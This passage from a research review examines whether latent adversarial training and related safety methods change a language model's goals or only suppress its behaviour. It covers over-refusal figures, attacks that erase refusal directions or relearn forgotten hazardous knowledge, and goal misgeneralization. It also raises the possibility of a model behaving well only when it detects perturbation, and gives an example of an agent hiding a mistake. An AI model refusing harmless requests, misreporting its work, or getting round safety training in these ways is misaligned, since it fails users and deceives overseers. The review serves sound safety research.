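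The results for Mistral, which started with much weaker safety training, suggest another explanation for part of the effect. Merzouk and colleagues trained it for only eight steps. Before those steps, it complied with 79% of plain harmful requests and 78% of those with a GCG string attached. Afterwards, it complied with 33% of the plain requests but only 3% of those with the string.

An attack that searches for the most effective string to add to a request should succeed at least as often as adding nothing. Here the string made the attack fail more often, so the trained model was probably reacting to the strange text as well as to the harm in the request. A model that had learned the goal of avoiding harm should have recognized harmful requests most easily without the added string.

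Even a clear success would not show that the model had learned the objective its trained answers describe. Merzouk and colleagues cite work showing that the traits models report often fail to predict their behaviour. Their experiment shows that training on self-descriptions can change how a model responds to harmful requests, but the same change could come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer in general.

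### What the added safety cost

Reluctance to answer should also show up in tasks unrelated to harm. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, from February 2026, measured both safety and general usefulness. Its own defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that changed when they wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, then shifted those features back while the model ran.

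They compared this defence with LAT at a radius of 6.0, using twelve jailbreaks. The safety scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less harmful answers. The other columns show the percentage of harmless formatting and content instructions that each model followed.

| Model | Safety, original | Safety, after LAT | Instructions followed, original | Instructions followed, after LAT |
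|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 53.3 | 79.5 | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 53.9 | 91.3 | 65.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56.2 | 99.3 | 81.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.5% | 17.4% |

As a model became safer, it got worse at following harmless instructions. The Llama-3.1 result can't show that the model learned to avoid harm while remaining helpful, because the model had largely stopped being helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided most of this damage by including harmless conversations in training. The LAT objective given in the sparse-autoencoder comparison has no term for harmless prompts, which may be why the damage was much greater there.

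Qwen2.5 may have lost little because the perturbations disturbed it less. Chen and colleagues needed perturbations ten times as large in Qwen2.5 as in Llama-3 or Mistral, perhaps because its hidden states are generally larger. A weaker disturbance would also explain why Qwen2.5's safety improved least.

Steering with the sparse autoencoder did not consistently beat LAT. When the researchers allowed no usefulness measure to fall by more than ten points, steering raised Llama-3.1's safety score only to 74.1. On Qwen2.5 the safety score reached 70.4, and LAT was safer and more useful. The paper reports that, with looser limits, steering made Llama-3.1 about as safe as LAT did and preserved markedly more of its usefulness. Developers can choose the trade-off between safety and usefulness while the steered model runs, whereas LAT fixes it during training.

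The steering defence also worked on attacks that the researchers had left out when choosing features. They did not include LAT in that comparison, but LAT's training data also contained none of the twelve jailbreaks. The requests inside the jailbreaks were more familiar, since many came from AdvBench, the collection Sheshadri and colleagues started from when generating their training requests.

### Broad refusal and a changed goal

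This transfer has at least two possible explanations. The model may now aim to avoid causing harm, and so resist any attack that would lead it to do so. Or it may have become more likely to refuse anything suspicious, unusual or close to a sensitive subject. Either change would lead the model to refuse under new jailbreaks, so a lower attack success rate isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

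The training gives a reason to expect broad refusal. The adversary can get a harmful answer by moving the hidden state of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one. One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison does this by adding the average difference between the two. The label is still a refusal, so the model learns to refuse when its hidden state resembles that of a harmless request. The CoinRun agent's fixed label caused the same problem. A loss term for harmless prompts discourages these refusals, but only on prompts like those in the training data.

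To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether the model answers when refusing would be wrong. For example, a parent may urgently need to know which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A model that aims to prevent harm should answer, but one that refuses anything about poisons won't.

OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, partly provides this control. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that models refused. The first two rows come from a harder subset, chosen because widely used models often refuse its prompts, so those rows aren't comparable with the others.

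| Study and model | Original | After LAT | After the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues, Qwen3 | 53% | 99% | 66% |
| Le and colleagues, Llama | — | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Mistral | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

LAT increased wrongful refusals in every model that had a comparison figure, and roughly quadrupled them in Chen and colleagues' three models. A model that refuses 99% of harmless prompts can't be distinguishing them from harmful ones, no matter how rarely it answers harmful ones. Broad refusal therefore explains at least part of LAT's success on new attacks. It also counts against the claim that these models learned the intended goal, since their developers wanted them to answer harmless prompts.

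Merzouk and colleagues used the same benchmark to defend their personality training. They reasoned that if it worked only by making the model refuse more, wrongful refusals would have risen in proportion to the fall in harmful compliance. The wrongful refusal rate rose by 13 points, whereas it reached 99% under standard LAT at a similar level of safety. This is good evidence that general reluctance doesn't account for the whole effect in Qwen3. But Le and colleagues found a rate of 97.3% with the same approach, so the advantage doesn't hold for every model and training set-up.

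Chen and colleagues' target-free version also reduced wrongful refusals compared with targeted LAT, although three of the four alternative methods reduced them further in Mistral. The training data included a thousand other prompts from OR-Bench, so the models had been trained on this kind of borderline request. Making the perturbations stronger than the best setting for Qwen2.5 clearly increased wrongful refusals and slightly reduced robustness. One would expect this if large perturbations move harmful requests into regions where the model should answer.

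A model could pass this control and still have the wrong goal. It might refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, but pursue some other objective in tasks that involve no harmful request. For example, an agent told to finish a project might hide a mistake so that its work looks complete. OR-Bench wouldn't detect this, because it only scores whether a model answers or refuses, and the right response here is to report the mistake without being asked.

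## What is found inside models after the training

A model's answers can't show whether latent adversarial training (LAT) removed the mechanism behind a bad behaviour or only made it harder to trigger, for example by raising its activation threshold. The two outcomes leave different weights, but nobody can yet read the difference directly from a language model, so researchers look for indirect signs of what remains.

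### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Safety-trained chat models represent refusal largely as a single direction in the hidden state, and erasing this direction makes them answer harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LAT changes this. It compares three versions of Llama-2 7B: the released chat model, one trained further with perturbed word embeddings, and one trained further with the original, untargeted form of LAT at layer 4.

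They paired 100 harmful instructions, such as a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, with harmless ones, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. For each pair, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each instruction and took the difference. They averaged these differences at layer 14 of 32 to get the refusal direction.

They then used singular value decomposition to see how far the individual differences lined up. This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. If σ<sub>k</sub> is the singular value for direction *k*, that direction's share of the variation is

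$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If all the pairs differed in the same way, the leading direction would account for 100% of the variation. In the released model it accounted for 49.4%, and the next direction for 4.8%. Training on perturbed embeddings gave similar shares of 43.8% and 4.8%. After LAT, the shares were about 54% and 20%, so the two directions together accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation.

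Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, and they describe this result as a more concentrated representation. That description fits the two directions taken together, but most of the increase came from the second, so a single direction may describe refusal in the LAT model less completely than "concentrated" suggests. A concentrated representation also need not come from a simple mechanism. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that the simpler representations produced by adversarial training did not always come with smaller circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task).

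### Erasing the refusal direction

Abbas and colleagues then attacked the models by removing the refusal direction. If *r* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the attack replaces each hidden state *x* with

$$x' = x - (r\cdot x)\,r$$

at every layer and token position. They tried this on 520 harmful requests, using directions computed from different models. The table shows how often each model still refused.

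| Model attacked | Its own direction | The released model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| After LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When all three models were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refused most often. When each model was attacked with the direction computed from that model, the LAT model refused least often, because its direction was the most damaging to every model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT may protect a model against known attacks but expose it to attacks designed for that model.

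The 95% confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that LAT left the model worse off than the released version against its own direction. The gap between 16.9% and 38.1% is much too large to be chance, and so is the LAT model's lead over the released model when both were tested against the LAT direction.

The unfavourable finding also depends on attackers using only the direction computed from the model they are attacking. Anyone who can erase a direction already has the weights, and could run LAT on a copy to obtain the more damaging direction. The LAT version refused 16.9% of requests under the most effective direction tested on it, compared with 13.7% and 10.8% for the other two versions under theirs. All three rates are low for a model that normally refuses nearly every plain harmful request.

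A model whose refusals depend on one removable direction could still have the goal of avoiding harm. The direction may represent the recognition that a request is harmful. Erasing it would then stop the refusals without changing the goal, just as hiding the coin from the coin-seeking agent would stop it from going to the coin without changing its goal. If the direction instead represents a decision to refuse, erasing it bypasses that decision and leaves the recognition in place. Abbas and colleagues say they are uncertain what their directions mean, so the attack can't show which goal the model has.

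In plots of hidden states at four layers, latent adversarial training (LAT) appeared to make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Harmful computation can produce activations that look harmless to a monitor, so harmless-looking hidden states don't show that the computation is gone.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Before these experiments, researchers already had doubts about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered whether fine-tuning might delete an unwanted capability, strengthen another that takes its place, or add a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

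They studied small transformers whose capabilities they had chosen. One model could count the letter *a* in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s always exceeded the number of *a*s by a fixed amount *q*. The model could answer correctly on that data by counting the *a*s as before and adding *q*, but this would fail on other strings. Relying on this shortcut is the same kind of error as an agent going right instead of seeking the coin.

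The fine-tuned models usually kept their original capability. Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in a few components in the latter half of the network, and removing a few weights or neurons could make a model return to its original task. They could also recover the original answers from the hidden states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations. A few steps of further training revived the old capability. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model for an apparently unrelated purpose.

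*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar result for preference training that made GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. The training barely changed any of the parameters, including the weight vectors that promote toxic words. Many tiny changes elsewhere together kept the model from activating those vectors, which could still produce toxic text if reactivated.

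These studies describe ordinary fine-tuning, usually with small learning rates and no adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the wrapper hypothesis as a reason to try LAT, which they hoped would change the mechanisms beneath the wrapper.

### Retraining on two examples

Relearning tests whether training has deleted knowledge from a model or only suppressed it. A model should need to learn deleted knowledge again from material that contains it, but a little further training may bring back suppressed knowledge.

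Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models that had been trained to forget hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge, giving each up to 20 steps on the same two examples. They tested each model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept its highest score. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models trained without latent adversarial training (LAT), and 59.9% for models trained with it.

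Two examples can't contain the answers to the 1,000 questions in such a test, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights after LAT.

The lower percentage with LAT may reflect deeper initial forgetting rather than slower relearning. On the cybersecurity test, the original model scored 43.2%. One forgetting method reduced this to 28.4% without LAT and 24.4% with it. Retraining raised both scores by 6.6 points, which closed 45% of the gap without LAT but only 35% with it, because the LAT model had started further below the original. With another method, retraining raised biology accuracy by 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 points with it. The LAT model still finished lower, at 55.4% compared with 63.0%, because it had forgotten more before retraining.

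Later studies of forgetting methods give more evidence that the knowledge remains. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on the biology it had been trained to forget also restored forgotten cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Biology documents can't teach a model about computer attacks, so the retraining must have undone a shared form of suppression. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks on a model's inputs with attacks that change the model itself, and found that fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring suppressed capabilities.

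The content of the retraining also affects how easily knowledge returns. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it stopped producing a memorized secret. A single training step on the secret made the model produce it again, and a probe could read the secret from the hidden states throughout. But 50 steps of training on other text from the same subject did not restore it. Suppression can therefore be shallow and still survive the kind of incidental retraining that worried Jain and colleagues.

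Models that never learned dangerous material can resist fine-tuning for much longer than models that learned it and then lost it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on data with the dangerous material filtered out. These models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Sheshadri and colleagues' models, with or without latent adversarial training (LAT), needed at most 20 steps on two examples to recover much of the knowledge they had lost.

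Relearning tests measure a model's stored knowledge, which is a capability, so they provide little evidence about its goals. A model with the intended goal could relearn dangerous facts as quickly as one with a harmful goal. Retraining also changes the model, so its answers afterwards don't show what goal it had before.

### Whether safety training deletes harmful circuits

Knowing how to make a weapon is different from having the machinery to turn that knowledge into an answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for this machinery in individual weights. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much each weight contributed to producing them. If *L* is the loss on a harmful answer, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that answer, setting a weight *W* to zero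 changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

They set to zero the weights whose removal would raise this loss most, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. The zeroed weights were only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

The edited models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks, but they also refused some harmless requests. When the experimenters also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also affected other kinds, such as hate speech. The edited models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

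Orgad and colleagues found that the machinery for harmful answers was easier to separate from ordinary abilities in safety-trained models. If safety training only added a wrapper, this machinery should have changed little. They traced the change through successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers released its intermediate stages. When they disabled refusal, the apparent separation disappeared in the version that had just been through supervised fine-tuning, but some of it remained in versions from the preference-training stage onwards. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general, but the result suggests that safety training can reorganize the machinery for harmful answers as well as block its use.

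Training reorganizes the weights that produce harmful answers but doesn't delete them. The experimenters could still find these weights, and fine-tuning the edited models on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content.

*SafeSeek* (2026) isolated and removed a small safety circuit. The success rate of unfamiliar harmful requests then rose from 7.9% to 81.5%, while the score on a common-sense reasoning test fell by only 1.4 points. The rest of the network could evidently still produce harmful answers. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal circuits in models that had not yet had any safety training, and tracked how the training changed them. Safety training may therefore produce some refusal by strengthening existing circuits, which doesn't require dismantling anything harmful.

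Neither these studies nor Orgad and colleagues' experiments tested LAT, but Abbas and colleagues' attack allows a partial comparison. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in their edited models, the models neither refused nor gave usable answers. If LAT had deleted the machinery for harmful answers, Abbas and colleagues' attack, which erased the refusal direction, should have had the same result. Instead, it made the LAT model accept many of the harmful requests. This suggests that much of the machinery survived, at least after untargeted LAT, although a model can accept a request without answering it competently.

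The developers of targeted LAT hypothesized that it could remove the neural circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviour, and concluded that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The relearning results justify that caution, because a model that recovers much of its lost knowledge from two examples can't have lost all the circuitry behind it. Better behaviour under attack could result from either deleting part of the circuitry or suppressing it more strongly.

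### Stable regions in ordinary networks

Robustness to small changes in the hidden state would be more distinctive if ordinary networks lacked it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that they already have a good deal of it. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", and recorded their hidden states *A* and *B* after the first layer, at the last token. They then moved the hidden state gradually from *A* to *B* and measured how far the final hidden state moved:

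$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F(A) - F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|$$

Here *F* is the rest of the network and α runs from 0 to 1. Between unrelated prompts, *d* stayed almost flat near *A*, rose sharply, and flattened again near *B*, whereas it would rise in a straight line if the network responded evenly. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. These regions appear to correspond to differences in meaning, since *d* usually showed no sharp rise between similar prompts in the smallest model.

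Janiak and colleagues found no stable regions in networks with random weights. The regions appeared during ordinary training, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to seven billion parameters. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of prompts from English books and didn't involve safety training. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Changing the hidden state after layer 7 in one model also produced a jump, though a smoother one.

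An ordinary network can therefore resist small disturbances because it has learned to predict text, whatever goal its later behaviour serves. LAT is still not redundant, because moving a hidden state towards that of another prompt is a much milder test than searching for the most damaging direction, and LAT's adversary does find damaging changes in ordinary models. But a developer who reports that a model withstood some disturbance should compare it with the same model before LAT.

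The boundary of a stable region may also act like a trigger threshold. LAT could move this boundary further from ordinary inputs without changing how the model behaves beyond it.

### Recovering from steering

Larger models can also recover after a disturbance has affected their output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering their hidden states towards something unrelated. They adjusted the steering until a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B began describing body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

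When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses unstated recoveries. The models also differ in design and training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

Much of the self-correction seems to come from the model reading what it has just written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening tried to correct itself more often than a steered model did, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. But reading doesn't explain all of it. After a natural correction, the steered model's answers improved 2.1 times as much as they did when the experimenters supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. Setting 26 internal features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the recovery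 rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

This kind of resistance returns a model to its current task, whether or not the task is a good one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it could obstruct helpful steering as well as attacks, because the model can't distinguish between them. If a model had a harmful objective, the same resistance might protect that objective too. Resistance would then be a reason for concern if developers had not already established what the model was pursuing.

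### Detecting an injected concept

A model may also process a disturbed hidden state differently because it detects that something is unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models. He computed a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then added the vector to the hidden state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

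At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted as successful only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

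The model had been told that injections were possible. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Random vectors were harder to detect than concept vectors. Even when the experimenters made the random vectors much larger, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. They suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The researchers did not find this circuit in the model before post-training. In another model, supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce detection, which first appeared after preference training.

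A model can also carry signs of an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signals of injections in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which weakened in the final layers. The model's answers normally denied any injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

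These results raise a problem for LAT, which uses perturbations to stand in for unforeseen inputs. A model that can detect disturbances might learn to behave well specifically when its hidden state looks disturbed. Training would then do little to prevent the same bad behaviour when a real input produces it through reachable states. This is speculative, because the experiments used fixed concept vectors in models larger than those in the LAT studies, and none examined a model during LAT.

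The earlier tests also suggest that detecting perturbations does not fully explain LAT's benefits. LAT reduced the harmful answers produced by keywords and jailbreaks, which are part of the model's normal input and involve no perturbation to its hidden state. But a model that detects perturbations could still look more robust to them than it is to real inputs, so its score under LAT may overstate how well it will behave once the perturbations stop.

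## Experiments that intervene on a goal or on how it is learned

Most LAT studies measure harmful text or planted backdoors. To find out whether changing a hidden state can change a goal, researchers need a model whose possible goals lead to visibly different actions. Langosco and colleagues, who built the CoinRun agent, also trained such a model, an agent that looks for cheese in a maze.

### An agent drawn to both the cheese and the corner

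The maze agent starts at the bottom left and gets a reward for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent went to it in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined over 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted the outcome from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the walking route from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew, and predictions using all three were correct in 82.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance from the fork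 to the cheese seems to matter even when the walking distance stays the same, although only the walking distance affects how soon the agent gets its reward.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it learned the intended goal. Someone who tested it only with cheese close to the fork would probably conclude that it had learned the intended goal.

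They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, the hidden state consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. They inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese. To check whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the route mainly, but not exclusively, through the cheese's position.

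Setting just one of the 32,768 values to 5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. This worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

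In another experiment, the researchers recorded the hidden state with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the hidden state while the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, often behaving as if it were not there. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek the cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

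These edits changed the agent's route but may not have changed its goals. If a number represents where the cheese is, changing it gives the agent false information, and an agent that seeks cheese would act on it. Subtracting the cheese vector likewise resembles hiding the cheese. The corner vector may come closer to changing a goal, since Mini and colleagues suspect it raises the priority of going to the corner. However, they computed it by opening a path to the extreme top right, so it may also represent where the agent can go.

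The single-number edit is a real example of the label problem in LAT, because an adversary could make the same edit, and training would then penalize the agent for changing its route.

The balance between the two goals also depended on training. Langosco and colleagues had trained other networks with the cheese confined to blocks of different sizes. The two networks trained with the smallest blocks (one square and two by two) did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five corner at all. So it may be easier to influence a goal while the network is learning it than to edit it afterwards.

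### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can also fit more than one goal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it began recommending crimes in answers to unrelated questions. This spread of bad behaviour, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The code fits both a narrow goal, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave maliciously", just as the CoinRun levels fit two goals.

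Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to influence which lesson a model learns. Developers first find directions in the hidden state that represent an unwanted concept. They remove these directions throughout fine-tuning, then run the finished model normally. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions, each hidden state *h* becomes

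$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

This is the operation that Abbas and colleagues used to erase a refusal direction, extended to several directions. Because the directions are removed during training, the loss can fall only through weight changes that work without them.

Nadaf tested this kind of removal on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the hidden states gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated topics. He then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice and used another language model to judge its answers to other questions.

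Without the removal, 27.7% of the answers were misaligned. Removing the directions during fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The random directions may have carried less of the network's activity, so this control doesn't rule out that removing any equally active directions would have helped.

The timing of the intervention made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the directions only while a fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36%. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a model that had learned behaviour its training data warned against. Setting four internal features to zero while the trained model was answering left the behaviour at 88%, but doing so during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability.

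However, Nadaf's model also failed to learn the narrow lesson. Its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although he had set in advance a limit of 5 points on the drop. The score partly measures how misaligned the answers are, so anything that improved all the answers would lower it. He therefore can't tell whether the removal prevented a malicious disposition or took away the model's ability to represent a bad character. Either way, the model learned neither the narrow lesson nor the broad one, so the experiment did not make it choose the narrow one.

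A model might also learn the unwanted objective through directions that the developers did not remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to strengthen refusal. It repeatedly finds the directions a model uses to refuse and removes them during further training on harmful prompts, which allows new refusal mechanisms to develop. If training can produce a second mechanism for refusal, it might also produce a second mechanism for an unwanted objective.

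Nadaf proposes a test of whether an intervention has removed a disposition or only hidden it. He adds the unwanted directions back at increasing strength and records when the bad behaviour returns. After he edited a finished model's weights to remove the directions, the behaviour returned at no greater strength than in the unedited model. If a model trained with LAT needed more strength, the result would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that LAT had raised a trigger threshold.

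### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a use of persona vectors, which are directions in the hidden state that correspond to character traits. For an "evil" vector *e*, researchers collect a model's answers under malicious and helpful instructions and subtract the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. During fine-tuning, they add the vector at a chosen layer:

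$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

where α is the steering strength. They stop adding it once training ends.

Suppose fitting the training data requires an amount *d* of the trait, and the weights contribute *w*. If steering adds α, the total is *w* + α, so training moves *w* towards *d* − α. If *d* is 4 and α is 3, the weights need to contribute only 1, and the trait falls to that level when the steering stops. Subtracting the steering vector during training would instead require the weights to contribute 7. Real networks are not this simple, but one result fits the prediction. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

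Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on four datasets of subtly bad answers. They then asked the models general questions and new questions on the same subject as the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same subject, no steering | Same subject, steering |
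|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by 96.6% on average. The insecure-code result is the clearest case of changing which lesson a model learns, because the model kept the narrow behaviour but lost the broad one. With the other datasets, steering also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. In a 32-billion-parameter version, misaligned medical answers fell from 64.3% to 3.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

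Steering did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks through ordinary fine-tuning, but it did interfere with reinforcement learning. Without steering, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at strength 1, accuracy finished at 66.0%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and the steered model probably produced too few correct ones to learn from. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to influence goals, since the CoinRun and maze agents learned their goals through reinforcement learning.

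In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by training models directly on examples of the unwanted trait. Without steering, the three trained models expressed sycophancy or hallucination at rates of 89% to 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed.

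Steering against hallucination had a larger effect on refusal than on hallucination itself. In one model, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded 72.3% of the time without steering and 4.4% with it, but hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that steering largely counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and results were mixed across safety tests. Each setting had only one training run, but the results suggest that a vector named after one trait can also affect others.

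A related method, inoculation prompting, puts the unwanted trait in the instructions instead of the hidden state. Developers might train the model with an instruction that it is an evil assistant, then remove the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that the resulting models rarely show the trait by default, but that an instruction such as "You are evil" can bring it back relatively easily. The models had therefore learned the trait, but showing it depended on the prompt, much like a backdoor. Adding the persona vector back after training would test whether preventative steering similarly makes the trait depend on the vector.

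### How these methods differ from LAT

Preventative steering and targeted LAT both push the hidden state towards bad behaviour during training. In targeted LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues' method, the model learns to give the desirable answer despite the push. In preventative steering, the training answers may themselves be bad, and the push supplies the trait that training would otherwise build into the weights.

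In the earlier equation, LAT sets *d* to 0, so the weights would have to contribute −α to cancel a constant push. But LAT's adversary chooses a new perturbation for each example, so no constant contribution can cancel them all. The network has to become less sensitive to a range of changes, including changes to information it needs. Preventative steering doesn't require this, because its vector stays the same throughout training.

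Concept ablation and preventative steering also act while the model is still learning how to generalize from new data. Most LAT experiments instead start with a finished model and train it to behave the same way when its hidden state is perturbed. If the model already has a wrong goal that produces good behaviour on the training examples, this training does not push it to learn a different one.

Developers have to know which concept to remove or add, whereas untargeted LAT lets the adversary find failures that nobody has identified. The model must also already represent the concept. Nadaf could extract his directions in advance because he began with a trained language model. A CoinRun agent that starts from random weights has no direction for "the right-hand end" that developers could remove.

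### A direct test on CoinRun

No published study appears to have applied LAT to an agent with a misgeneralized goal and then measured its goal in changed conditions. Some reinforcement learning research comes close. *Network Randomization* (2019) trained agents on randomly perturbed inputs, with CoinRun among its test environments, and found that they also became more resistant to adversarial changes to the image. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets one agent alter the part of another agent's network that processes observations. Both aim at robust performance, but good performance on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't show whether an agent is seeking the coin or running right.

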